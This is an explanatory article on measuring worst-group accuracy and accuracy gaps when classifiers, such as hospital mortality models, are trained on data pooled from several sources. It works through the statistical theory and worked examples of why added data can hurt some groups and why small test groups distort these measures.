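# Worst-Group Accuracy and Accuracy Gaps When Training Data Come from Several Sources, and the Noise of Small Test Groups

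## Groups, sources and the two measures

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for instance intensive-care patients into those likely to survive and those likely to die. Developers train it on examples with known answers, then test it on others not used in training. Its accuracy is the share of test cases it classifies correctly.

A model can be accurate overall and still do very poorly on some people, so researchers also divide the population into groups and report accuracy for each. Groups are often defined by race, sex or age, and a group can also combine a trait with the right answer, such as the patients of one hospital who have pneumonia. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how much average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group can differ. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds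 of land or water, mostly putting waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and trained an image model of the time to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Before training, they defined four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The model got 97.3% of test images right on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

A source is a place or process that data come from, such as a hospital or a state. The same groups can appear in many sources. For example, most hospitals treat patients of several races, but the proportions differ greatly between hospitals.

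Accuracy by group matters most where a prediction affects a patient's care. In January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers explain how a device performs across important subgroups. The FDA generally considers it appropriate to break results down by patient characteristics such as sex, age and race, by geographic site and by data collection equipment. It also wants a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) with every performance estimate. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalizing it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

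When a model performs poorly on a group, the usual advice is to collect more data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) calls "improving the data" a vague, catch-all remedy and notes that developers have, in most cases, already used all the data that match the setting where the model will be used. Any additional data must then come from other sources, and *When More is Less* (Compton and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a second hospital's records can lower the accuracy of the worst group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) had already obtained good results for the worst group by discarding examples until the groups were balanced, and on that evidence questioned the mantra "just collect more data".

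### Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap

Take a classifier, a test set, and a list of groups fixed in advance. For each group *g*:

Acc(*g*) = correct predictions in group *g* ÷ test cases in group *g*

The two measures follow from these group accuracies:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest Acc(*g*) over all groups

accuracy gap = the largest Acc(*g*) − the smallest Acc(*g*)

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, use both and call the gap "disparity", a word that other papers share.

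The table below applies the formulas to invented numbers for three groups. It shows one model and two alternatives, the same model retrained with records from source X or with records from source Y.

| | Test cases | Starting model | With source X | With source Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 920 right (92%) | 970 right (97%) | 850 right (85%) |
| Group B | 400 | 344 right (86%) | 356 right (89%) | 328 right (82%) |
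| Group C | 200 | 150 right (75%) | 156 right (78%) | 144 right (72%) |
| All cases | 1,600 | 88.4% | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Accuracy gap | | 17 points | 19 points | 13 points |

With source X every group does better, but the gap widens from 17 points to 19 because group A, the best, gains 5 points and group C, the worst, gains only 3. With source Y every group does worse, but the gap shrinks to 13 points because group A loses more than group C. Somebody who looked only at the gap would choose Y, even though all three groups did better with the original model. As long as the same groups stay at the top and the bottom, the change in the gap equals the best group's change minus the worst group's change, so you can't tell from it whether either group improved.

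The best and worst groups can change. Suppose new data raise only group C's accuracy, from 75% to 90%. Group B, still at 86%, is now the worst, so worst-group accuracy rises by 11 points although group C gained 15. The gap falls from 17 points to 6.

Both measures also have the weaknesses of accuracy. Most classifiers produce a probability, and a cutoff turns it into a yes or a no, so moving the cutoff can change every group's accuracy. Shen and colleagues therefore chose one fixed cutoff on a separate set of validation cases before they compared groups. Accuracy also depends on how common the outcome is in each group. They were predicting deaths in intensive care, and only 1.9% of patients died at hospital 73, against 5–10% at others. A rule that predicts survival for everybody would be right for about 98% of patients at hospital 73 and 90–95% at the others, a gap of several points even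 though the rule ignores every patient's record.

### Two ways for a training set to grow

Hospital 443 is one of 12 hospitals that Shen and colleagues took from the eICU Collaborative Research Database, a collection of intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals. They use it as an example of a hospital that has trained on all its own records and must get any more from the other 11. Suppose it has 1,500 training records, the number they took from each hospital, and wants 6,000.

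A training set can grow by sequential addition, which means using up one source before starting on the next. For example, Hospital 443 trains on its own 1,500 records, then adds 1,500 from a second hospital, and so on. Shen and colleagues regard this as the common case because each new source takes extra money and effort. In fixed-mixture growth, the training set gets larger while each source keeps the same share of it. This is roughly what would happen in a network of hospitals that all send in records at a steady rate.

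| Training records | Sequential addition: own + others | Fixed-mixture growth: own + others |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,500 + 0 (100% own) | 375 + 1,125 (25% own) |
| 3,000 | 1,500 + 1,500 (50% own) | 750 + 2,250 (25% own) |
| 6,000 | 1,500 + 4,500 (25% own) | 1,500 + 4,500 (25% own) |

Both routes can end at the same 6,000 records. Under fixed-mixture growth only the size of the training set changes, so a rise or fall in accuracy is an effect of size. Under sequential addition the make-up changes too, because once the training set has outgrown the hospital's own *m* records, their share of its *n* records is *m*/*n*, which falls as *n* grows. A drop in accuracy between 1,500 and 6,000 records could then come from the new patients being unlike the old ones, and a rise could come from the larger number of records despite that difference. Researchers call such a difference between the training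 and test populations a distribution shift.

Adding data from another hospital also changes the mix of groups. In Tan and colleagues' counts for the same 12 hospitals, 1,352 of 2,580 patients at hospital 443 were Black, compared with 41 of 2,762 at hospital 338. If hospital 443 took 1,500 typical records of its own and added 1,500 typical records from hospital 338, the number of Black patients in its training set would rise slightly, from about 786 to about 808, but their share would fall from 52% to 27%.

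### Two kinds of test set

A reference test set contains only cases from the source where the model is meant to work. For hospital 443, these are the hospital's own patients who were kept out of training. A pooled test set, which Shen and colleagues call a "generalized test set", mixes cases from all the sources.

The choice of test set can reverse a result. Suppose hospital 443 adds training records from the other 11 hospitals. Accuracy on its own patients falls from 90% to 87%, and accuracy at each of the others rises from 80% to 84%. On a pooled test set with equal numbers of patients from all 12 hospitals, accuracy rises from 80.8% to 84.3%, a gain of about 3.4 points. On the reference test set, it falls by 3 points. A company that sells one model to all 12 hospitals should care about the pooled figure, and probably about each hospital's figure, while a doctor at hospital 443 should care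 about the reference figure.

The advantage of pooling is that it can supply more test cases for a group that is rare at one source. At hospital 199, Tan and colleagues count 2,434 White patients among 2,529, along with 48 in the category "Other", 42 Black patients and 3 Asian patients. A reference test set of 400 patients, the size used in both studies, would contain about 385 White patients, 8 "Other" patients and 7 Black patients, and quite possibly no Asian patients. A pooled test set of 400 from all 12 hospitals, in proportion to their size, would have about 62 Black patients. But roughly a quarter of those would come from hospital 443, and accuracy on them may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy on Black patients at hospital 199.

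### True and measured accuracy

Seven or eight patients are very few for judging a model, and a standard formula shows roughly how imprecise the result is. True accuracy, *p*, is the share of cases the classifier would get right across the whole population that the test set represents, and it cannot be observed. Measured accuracy is the share it gets right in the test set, and this share varies with the patients drawn. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same distinction for tests of language models, treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set.

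Each test case then behaves like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "right" with probability *p*. The variance of one such toss is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the average of *n* independent tosses is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *n* is the test-group size, the number of test cases in the group. The formula does not include the size of the whole test set or of the training set. Since *p* is unknown, people substitute the measured accuracy. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured accuracy to 1.96 above it.

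For a group with *p* = 0.9, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, so the standard error is 0.3/√*n*. The table gives the standard error for the White patients in hospital 199's test set, for a group that makes up a tenth of 400 patients, and for the "Other" patients at hospital 199.

| Test cases in the group | Standard error | Usual 95% interval around a measured 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 385 | 1.5 points | 87.0% to 93.0% |
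| 40 | 4.7 points | 80.7% to 99.3% |
| 8 | 10.6 points | 69.2% to 110.8% |

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, halving it takes four times as many cases. Even if the model were equally good for all three groups, its measured accuracy for the group of eight would typically be about seven times as far from its true accuracy as the measurement for the group of 385.

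The formula requires independent test cases, but hospital records are often not independent. MIMIC-IV, a hospital database that Tan and colleagues also use, holds 546,028 admissions of just over 265,000 patients, about two each. A model that is wrong about a patient once is likely to be wrong about the same patient again, so two admissions of one patient carry less information than admissions of two different patients. Miller gives a correction for clustered cases like these. On one reading test, where several questions share a passage, the correction made the standard error about three times as large.

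The interval reaches 110.8%, which is impossible for an accuracy. The standard error is correct when the cases are independent and *p* is known, but the interval also assumes that measured accuracy follows a bell curve around the true value. That is approximately true for hundreds of cases and badly wrong for eight. Eight cases allow only nine possible scores, and 90% is not one of them. If true accuracy is 90%, the classifier gets all eight right 43% of the time, seven right 38% of the time, and six or fewer right (a measured accuracy of 75% or lower) the remaining 19% of the time. When it gets all eight right, putting the measured 100% into the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true accuracy is still uncertain.

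Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this kind of interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) for its bell curve, when there are fewer than a few hundred test cases. They found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test cases, also perform poorly on small samples. Better-suited frequentist methods and Bayesian intervals were much more reliable. The figure for 385 cases is therefore about right, the one for 40 is rough, and the one for 8 mainly gives a sense of scale.

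## Theory: why a group's accuracy can rise or fall when other sources are added

Even if every test group were large enough for measured accuracy to match true accuracy, a group's accuracy would still change as the training set grew, and theory can explain much of this change. The theory is easier to follow in terms of error, which is 1 minus accuracy. The worst group then has the highest error, and the gap between groups is the same in either measure.

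### More cases from the same population

Start with a training set that grows by adding cases like those already in it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

error(*g*) = noise(*g*) + bias(*g*) + variance(*g*)

If the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, the main prediction for a patient is the one that most of the models make. The optimal prediction is the one that would be right most often for patients with the same recorded details. Noise is the error that even the optimal prediction makes, because the record leaves out some of what decides the outcome. Bias (in the statistical sense, not unfairness) is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the optimal one, for instance because a straight-line model cannot fit a curved pattern.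 Variance arises when individual models' predictions differ from the main prediction because each model was trained on a different sample.

Models trained on different samples agree more as the samples grow, so variance shrinks, but noise stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can bring the expected gap to zero without either new information or worse-than-optimal predictions. A hospital in that position needs to record more about each patient, because adding patients won't close the gap.

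For yes-or-no predictions, however, variance adds to the error when the main prediction matches the optimal one but reduces it when the main prediction is wrong, because a model that disagrees with a wrong majority is right. Suppose patients of a certain type always die, and 60% of the models trained on small samples predict survival. The average error on these patients is 60%. If larger samples lead 90% of the models to predict survival, the error rises to 90%. So when a model is too simple for a small group with an unusual pattern, more data from the same population can make it wrong about that group more consistently.

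Usually, though, error falls with more data, steeply at first and then slowly. Chen and colleagues describe this with a learning curve for each group:

error(*g*) = *α* · *n_g*^(−*β*) + *δ*

Here *n_g* is the number of training cases from group *g*, *α* sets the size of the error that more data can remove, *β* sets how fast that error shrinks, and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Each group has its own *α*, *β* and *δ*. As data accumulate, the gap between two groups approaches the difference between their values of *δ*. Estimating *δ* is hard because, at practical sample sizes, the removable error is usually much larger.

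This curve depends only on the group's own cases. But developers usually train one model for everybody, and one group's cases can then help another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for that:

error(*g*) = *σ*² · *n_g*^(−*p*) + *τ*² · *n*^(−*q*) + *δ*

The group term, *σ*² · *n_g*^(−*p*), shrinks only when the training set gains cases from group *g*. The shared term, *τ*² · *n*^(−*q*), shrinks with each added case from any group, because *n* is the size of the whole training set. The floor, *δ*, does not shrink as data are added.

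Rolf and colleagues give an example in which both terms appear. Two groups share the same relationship between the recorded variables and the outcome, but each has its own starting level. Every case helps estimate the relationship, while only a group's own cases help estimate its starting level. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, the shared term disappears. If group membership has no bearing on the outcome and the model reflects that, the group term disappears.

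In this example, two groups share the constants *σ*² = 2, *τ*² = 1, *p* = *q* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.05. The training set has 3,000 cases from group A and 300 from group B. Group A's error is 2/√3,000 + 1/√3,300 + 0.05, or about 10.4%. Group B's error is 2/√300 + 1/√3,300 + 0.05, or about 18.3%. The table shows three ways to add 6,000 cases, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| | Cases from A | Cases from B | Error of A | Error of B | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
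|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000 | 300 | 10.4% | 18.3% | 7.9 points | 81.7% |
| Add 6,000 from A | 9,000 | 300 | 8.1% | 17.6% | 9.4 points | 82.4% |
| Add 6,000 in the same proportions | 8,455 | 845 | 8.2% | 12.9% | 4.7 points | 87.1% |
| Add 6,000 from B | 3,000 | 6,300 | 9.7% | 8.6% | 1.1 points | 90.3% |

When all the new cases come from group A, both groups' errors fall, but the gap between them widens from 7.9 to 9.4 points. Group B's error falls by 0.7 points, through the shared term alone, while group A's falls by 2.2 points, through both terms. When the new cases come from group B, B improves so much that A becomes the worst group.

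Because the first few hundred cases from a group lower its error far more than later ones do, a small group should make up more of the training set than of the population, even if the developer cares only about average error. Rolf and colleagues show that the best share for a group is proportional to (*γσ*²)^(1/(*p*+1)), where *γ* is its share of the population. If group B is 10% of the population and the constants are those above, B should supply about 19% of the training cases. The two groups should supply equal numbers if the goal is the lowest error in the worst group. The formula assumes that both groups have the same exponent, but the exponents often differed when Rolf and colleagues fitted them to real data. The conclusion that training and test proportions should differ doesn't depend on this formula, though. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in many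 settings mismatched training proportions improve test performance, even when learning about one part of the mixture teaches the model nothing about another.

Every term in the formula from Rolf and colleagues falls or stays level as the number of cases grows, so added data can widen the gap between groups but can never raise any group's error. This result assumes that a group's new cases come from the same population as its old ones, which is often untrue when the new cases come from a second hospital.

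### Cases from a different population

An average is the simplest model that can get worse with more data. Suppose a hospital wants to know the average of some laboratory value among its patients. It has measured *n* of them and borrows the records of *m* patients from a second hospital, where the average is higher by *D*. At both hospitals, patients' values vary around the local average with variance *s*². The analyst averages all *n* + *m* records together.

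The error follows in three steps. First, if the true average at home is *μ*, the pooled records average (*nμ* + *m*(*μ* + *D*))/(*n* + *m*) in expectation, which equals *μ* + *mD*/(*n* + *m*). The shared average is therefore off by *mD*/(*n* + *m*) because of the borrowed patients. Second, it also varies by chance, with variance *s*²/(*n* + *m*). Third, the expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the systematic error:

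error = *s*²/(*n* + *m*) + (*mD*/(*n* + *m*))²

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) starts from the same calculation. The next table uses *s*² = 1, *n* = 20 and *D* = 0.3.

| Borrowed patients | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| 80 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
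| 200 | 0.005 | 0.074 | 0.079 |

The error is lowest at about 8 borrowed patients. At 25 it is the same as with none, and beyond 25 it is higher. As the number of borrowed patients grows without limit, the error approaches *D*², or 0.09, which is what the hospital would get by using only the other hospital's records.

The dip occurs because the first few borrowed patients reduce the variance immediately, while the squared bias starts at zero and grows slowly. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at *m* = *ns*²/(2*nD*² − *s*²), here 7.7. If 2*nD*² is smaller than *s*², there is no minimum and every additional borrowed patient helps. With 20 patients, this happens when the shift is below about 0.16.

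A hospital with more data of its own gains less from outside data. With 200 home patients instead of 20, the best possible mixture lowers the error by only 1.4%, and adding more than 11 outside patients raises it.

Suppose the hospital has 20 patients from each of two groups and estimates a separate average for each, and the second hospital supplies *m* patients from each group. For group X the two hospitals are alike, so *D* is 0. For group Y, *D* is 0.3, perhaps because the second hospital sends its milder cases from that group elsewhere. The table's variance column gives group X's error and the total gives group Y's, so the gap between them is the squared bias. With 8 borrowed patients per group, both groups have lower error than with none, but group Y's error is already higher than group X's. With 80, group X's error has fallen by four fifths from its starting value, while group Y's has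 risen by about a third.

Classifiers often use averages to set their cutoffs. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) study a classifier that places its cutoff halfway between the averages of two classes. They train it on cases from the target population together with cases in which both class averages have shifted by the same amount. As shifted cases are added, the variance part of the cutoff's error falls and the squared-bias part rises, as in the table, and the share of misclassified target cases first falls and then rises. In one example with 100 target cases and a moderate shift, the classifier did best with 28 shifted cases added.

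They found the same pattern in small image networks. They trained a network to tell birds from cats on a fixed number of upright pictures and a growing number of rotated ones. The error on upright pictures kept falling when the rotations were slight, but fell and then rose when they were large. At 60 and 135 degrees, the error was higher with 20 rotated pictures for each upright one than with some smaller number. Standard remedies, including artificially varying the training pictures and training the network on other images first, lowered the error overall but did not stop it from rising.

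Error doesn't always rise as data from another source are added. When De Silva and colleagues added pictures from ImageNet, a large image collection, to a training set for the similar CIFAR-10 collection, error on CIFAR-10 pictures fell throughout, though more slowly than with extra CIFAR-10 pictures. With more target cases, the dip in error became shallower or vanished, which fits the calculation for 200 home patients. A network can also go wrong in ways an average can't, such as by recognizing which hospital a case came from and using that to predict the diagnosis.

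Much of the harm comes from pooling every record with equal weight. Suppose the hospital averages its own patients and the borrowed patients separately, then combines the two averages with weight *w* on the borrowed one. The error becomes *w*²(*D*² + *s*²/*m*) + (1 − *w*)²*s*²/*n*. With 80 borrowed patients, pooling is equivalent to *w* = 0.8 and gives an error of 0.068. The best weight, about 0.33, lowers the error to 0.034, compared with 0.050 when the hospital uses only its own patients. Jain and colleagues show that in this problem the best weight always gives a lower error than using only the original data, however different the other source is.

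The best weight depends on *D*, which the hospital doesn't know. Jain and colleagues choose the weight by checking the error on held-out cases from the original source. If *D* differs between groups, each group needs its own weight, and a group with few cases from the original source has few held-out cases for choosing one. De Silva and colleagues also got good results from weighting in their networks, but only by marking the shifted pictures for the training procedure. In those tests the best weight on the target pictures was close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different pictures helped a little.

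### When a new source moves the training set away from the test population

Hospitals differ in many variables at once, which no single *D* captures. Shen and colleagues therefore use a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. They ask when sequential addition increases the divergence between the training set and the test population.

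Suppose the newest source contributes *n_k* cases and brings the training set to *n*. Their lemma states that the divergence ends up at least as high as it was before if

div(new source, test) − *c* · *n*/*n_k* ≥ div(enlarged training set, test)

The constant *c* is the average divergence of all the sources from the test population, weighted by their size, minus the divergence of the enlarged training set. The proof uses a family of divergences for which a mixture is never further from the test population than its parts are on average. Applying this property to the old training set gives an upper bound on its divergence, and rearranging that bound gives the condition. Roughly, the new source has to be further from the test population than the enlarged training set is, by a margin that depends on *c*.

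The margin matters because the sources' differences from the test population can cancel. Suppose half of the test population has diabetes, as do half of a hospital's 1,500 training records. The hospital adds 1,500 records from a source where 90% have it, which raises the share in the training set to 70%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the test population is 0.368 for the new source and 0.082 for the enlarged training set. Here *c* is 0.102 and the margin is 0.203, so the left side of the condition is 0.165. The condition holds, and the training set's divergence rises from 0 to 0.082. Now suppose the hospital's own records come from a ward where 30% have diabetes, and 70% have it in the new source. Each source has a divergence of 0.082, but the combined training set matches the test population exactly, so the divergence falls to zero.

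The lemma has several weaknesses as a guide to whether a hospital should add data. Nobody knows *c* in advance. Calculating it requires the divergence of the enlarged training set, and anyone who has that can compare it directly with the divergence before the addition.

The lemma also concerns divergence, which is connected to error only by an upper bound. Under this bound, which Shen and colleagues take from earlier work, error on the test population is at most the sum of the error on the training population, a term for the divergence, and a term for how well any single model could do on both. A higher bound does not mean a higher error. In the example of the shared average, the first borrowed patient already moves the pooled data away from the home population, yet the error falls until about the eighth. De Silva and colleagues calculated an older bound of this kind for their cutoff classifier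 and found it far too high to be informative, with no dip where the true error dipped. In Shen and colleagues' own results on census data, adding Californian records to a training set from South Dakota raised the divergence and lowered the accuracy of four types of model on South Dakotans, but a fifth, XGBoost, did not get worse.

The lemma also does not identify which group loses accuracy. If each group's share of the training set equals its share of the test population, the overall Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of the divergences within the groups, weighted by those shares. A source with a divergence of 1 in a group that makes up 5% of the records, and 0 in every other group, therefore has an overall divergence of 0.05. So does a source with a divergence of 0.05 in every group. The first source could ruin the model for the small group, while the second might hardly affect any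 group.

Some evidence seems to contradict the idea that more data can hurt. In *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, Hashimoto (2021) fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, from the size and make-up of its training set. According to Shen and colleagues, Hashimoto's experiments showed that excess loss, the amount above the lowest achievable loss, only fell as the training set grew, even when its mixture of sources matched the test population poorly.

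The two findings are compatible because Hashimoto held the mixture fixed as the training set grew. Under those conditions, a model can keep improving and still be worse than one trained on fewer patients, all from the right hospital. If a fixed share *w* of *N* records comes from the other hospital, the error of the shared average is *s*²/*N* + (*wD*)². Only the first term, the variance, depends on *N*, so adding records in the same proportions always lowers the error. But when three quarters of the records come from the other hospital and *D* is 0.3, the error never gets below 0.0506, whereas the hospital had an error of 0.05 with 20 patients of its own.

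A formula like Hashimoto's is most useful for choosing a mixture before the full training run. When Hashimoto extrapolated from a few small runs, the formula explained about 90% of the variation in loss on two standard tasks and 83% on the harder tasks of translation and question answering. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for large foundation models trained on text and images from many domains. Both methods predict loss on a chosen target, which could be a single group, but they don't predict the gap between groups.

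### Why discarding data can help the worst group

Under the formula from Rolf and colleagues, discarding data never lowers any group's error. In the first example, a developer who cut group A from 3,000 cases to 300 to match group B would close the gap, but both groups would then have an error of 20.6%, up from 18.3% for B. Yet Idrissi and colleagues got good results for the worst group with this kind of cut. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on where a classifier draws its boundary.

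They analyze the maximum-margin classifier, which draws a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Standard training of a linear model leads to this classifier when a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly. If each case has a single measurement, the boundary lies halfway between the highest case of the lower class and the lowest case of the upper class. Only those two cases determine the boundary, and the larger a class is, the more extreme its most extreme case is likely to be.

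Suppose 10,000 survivors have risk scores that follow a bell curve around −4, and 100 patients who died have scores that follow one around +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 10,000 scores typically lies about 3.7 from the mean, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.3. The highest survivor is therefore near −0.3 and the lowest death near 1.7. The boundary falls midway between them, at about 0.7, although the best position is 0. The classifier then misses about 5 in every 10,000 deaths, compared with about 0.3 in 10,000 for a boundary at 0. If the developer discards 9,900 survivors at random, the extremes of both groups lie about equally far from their means, and the boundary returns to about 0. This makes the classifier slightly less accurate on survivors and much more accurate on deaths.

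The effect depends on the tails of the distribution, or how far rare cases fall from the center. If the scores in each class were spread evenly over a fixed range, the most extreme of 10,000 cases would typically be only slightly farther from the center than the most extreme of 100. The boundary would stay close to the middle, and Chaudhuri and colleagues show that discarding data brings no systematic gain in that case.

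When the imbalance is between groups within the classes, it tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. In the bird photographs from Sagawa and colleagues, extreme examples from the large groups can tilt the boundary toward using the background, which hurts accuracy on the rare waterbirds on land. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the tails of the distributions, training on all the data makes the boundary rely on the background, and cutting the groups to equal size gives a lower worst-group error.

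They tested the idea on image networks by retraining only the last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs rose from 63% to 88%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities' faces, it rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. The gains were about as large when they reduced each image to four features, which is closer to the setting of the theorems.

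It is uncertain how much of that gain the theory explains. The abstract refers to "heavy tails", but the theorems compare bell curves and similar distributions with bounded ones. They leave out the distributions that statisticians usually call heavy-tailed, in which extreme values are much more common. They also assume that a linear boundary can separate the classes in training and that the groups have the same shape. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the effect might contribute to the success of discarding data. To discard data, a developer has to know which group each case belongs to. The smaller the worst group, the more data this removes, until the loss that Rolf and colleagues describe outweighs the benefit of a better boundary.

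### Why size does not cure unrepresentative sampling

Discarding cases at random to balance the groups changes their proportions, but it can't repair a source whose records misrepresent a group in the first place. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, shows how little size helps in that case. Meng writes the error of an average taken from a dataset as a product:

error = *ρ* · √((1 − *f*)/*f*) · *σ*

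Here *f* is the share of the population that the dataset covers, and *σ* is how much people vary in the quantity of interest. *ρ* measures data quality and is the correlation between a person's being in the dataset and that person's value. In a random sample, *ρ* is zero on average and usually tiny. If people with high values are a little less likely to be in the data, *ρ* is negative and stays negative however large the dataset is.

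Meng's example is a survey of about 2.3 million people, 1% of American voters, before the 2016 presidential election. Suppose a candidate has exactly 50% support, and that 0.95% of the supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Support among those who answer is then 47.5%. The error of 2.5 points equals the standard error of a random sample of 400 people, and Meng estimated that the actual survey was about as accurate as a random sample of that size. The usual formula, which assumes random sampling, gives a standard error of 0.03 points for 2.3 million answers, so anybody relying on it would be almost certain of the wrong result. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong result.

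Medical training sets can have the same defect. Shen and colleagues note that developers may drop patients whose records are incomplete. If one group's records are complete mainly when the patient is very ill, each new hospital that applies this rule adds more of that group's sickest patients, and the model learns more precisely about patients who don't represent the group.

Differences between sources matter most for a group that is rare at home. Hospital 199, for example, would have to get nearly all the Asian patients in its training set from other hospitals. With close to zero home cases, the shared-average formula gives an error of roughly *s*²/*m* + *D*². Adding more patients from other hospitals shrinks *s*²/*m* toward zero but does not change *D*².

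## Theory and simulation: why small test groups distort the worst score and the gap

These formulas describe true accuracy, but a hospital has only measured accuracies. Each group's measured accuracy is unbiased, meaning that over many random test sets it averages out to the group's true accuracy, even if the group has only seven patients. The lowest measured accuracy and the gap are biased, because chance helps decide which groups score lowest and highest.

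### Why the lowest score is too low on average

Suppose group C truly has the lowest accuracy. In any test set, the lowest measured score is either C's score or, if another group happens to do worse, a lower one. C's score averages out to its true accuracy, so the lowest score must average out to less than that, unless C comes last every time. By the same argument, the highest score is too high on average, and both errors widen the measured gap.

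Jensen's inequality is the general form of this argument. Imagine two test sets. Group A scores 70% on one and 90% on the other, and group B scores 90% and then 70%. The lowest score is 70% both times, so it averages 70%. But each group averages 80%, so the lowest average is 80%. Taking the minimum first and averaging afterwards never gives more than averaging first. Over all possible test sets, this means

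average of the lowest measured score ≤ lowest true accuracy

For the highest score the sign reverses. The inequality holds for any group sizes, and it doesn't require the groups' scores to be independent.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, notes that researchers in several fields have rediscovered this bias, and relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from somebody who overestimated the prize. The paper proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates has no bias only if every option that is truly best always comes out on top. It also gives an upper limit for the bias with *K* options:

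bias ≤ √( (*K* − 1)/*K* × sum of the *K* variances )

By symmetry, the same limit applies to how far the lowest measured score falls, on average, below the true lowest score. For group accuracies, the variances in the limit are squared standard errors, so small groups contribute most of their sum. The bias can reach the limit when all the groups are alike, so a model that serves every group equally well is the hardest to measure.

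Tests of language models show the same pattern. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, gave Gemma 3 12B many different prompts and measured how well it did on each group. One task was to spot toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, with about 400 test comments for each. They resampled the test cases 4,000 times. With a typical prompt, the lowest-scoring identity stayed lowest in only 47% of the resamples, and the lowest score was 1.3 points too low on average. On a task with ten genres of text, one genre came last for every prompt and usually stayed last in the resamples, and the bias was only 0.1 points.

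### Three groups with the same true accuracy

With smaller groups the bias is much larger. The typical test set from hospital 199 has 385 White, 8 "Other" and 7 Black patients. If the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, the true gap is zero. The large group's score hardly varies, so the calculation fixes it at 90%. The group of eight gets a perfect score 43% of the time, and the group of seven 48%. Neither group can score exactly 90%, so each either gets a perfect score or scores below the large group.

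| Result in the two small groups | How often | Average worst score | Best score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 20.6% | 90.0% | 100% | 10.0 points |
| One perfect | 49.7% | 81.7% | 100% | 18.3 points |
| Neither perfect | 29.7% | 77.5% | 90% | 12.5 points |
| All test sets | 100% | 82.2% | 97.0% | 14.9 points |

A model that treats the three groups identically will therefore show a gap of about 15 points on average. The worst score is on average 7.8 points too low and the best 7.0 points too high, both within van Hasselt's limit of 12.7. The true gap is zero, but the smallest gap possible with these group sizes is 4.3 points. It occurs 14% of the time, when the model gets seven of eight examples right in one small group and six of seven in the other.

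### More groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested whether other measures of group differences have the same defect. They collected six measures from research papers, software tools and general statistics: the gap, the ratio of the best score to the worst, the largest distance of any group from the average, the average distance from the average, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, which comes from the study of economic inequality. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. The groups' true accuracies rose in equal steps from a lower limit to 90%, and they drew each group's number of correct predictions at random. Over 1,000 repetitions at each setting, all six measures were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

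The variance is the easiest of the six to analyze, because Lum and colleagues could write down its bias exactly:

average measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

For the three groups at hospital 199, the true variance is zero, but the second term is 0.0081, the same variance as if the groups' accuracies differed with a standard deviation of 9 points. Because the formula gives this excess, Lum and colleagues could build a corrected estimate from it.

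With a fixed number of test cases, more groups means fewer cases in each, so every score is noisier. More groups also means more chances for one of them to have an unusually bad or good result. In Lum and colleagues' setup, if the model is right 90% of the time for everybody, the expected gap is about 2 points with five groups of 1,000 people and about 26 points with 150 groups of 33. Lum and colleagues warn that a model could look more unequal by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

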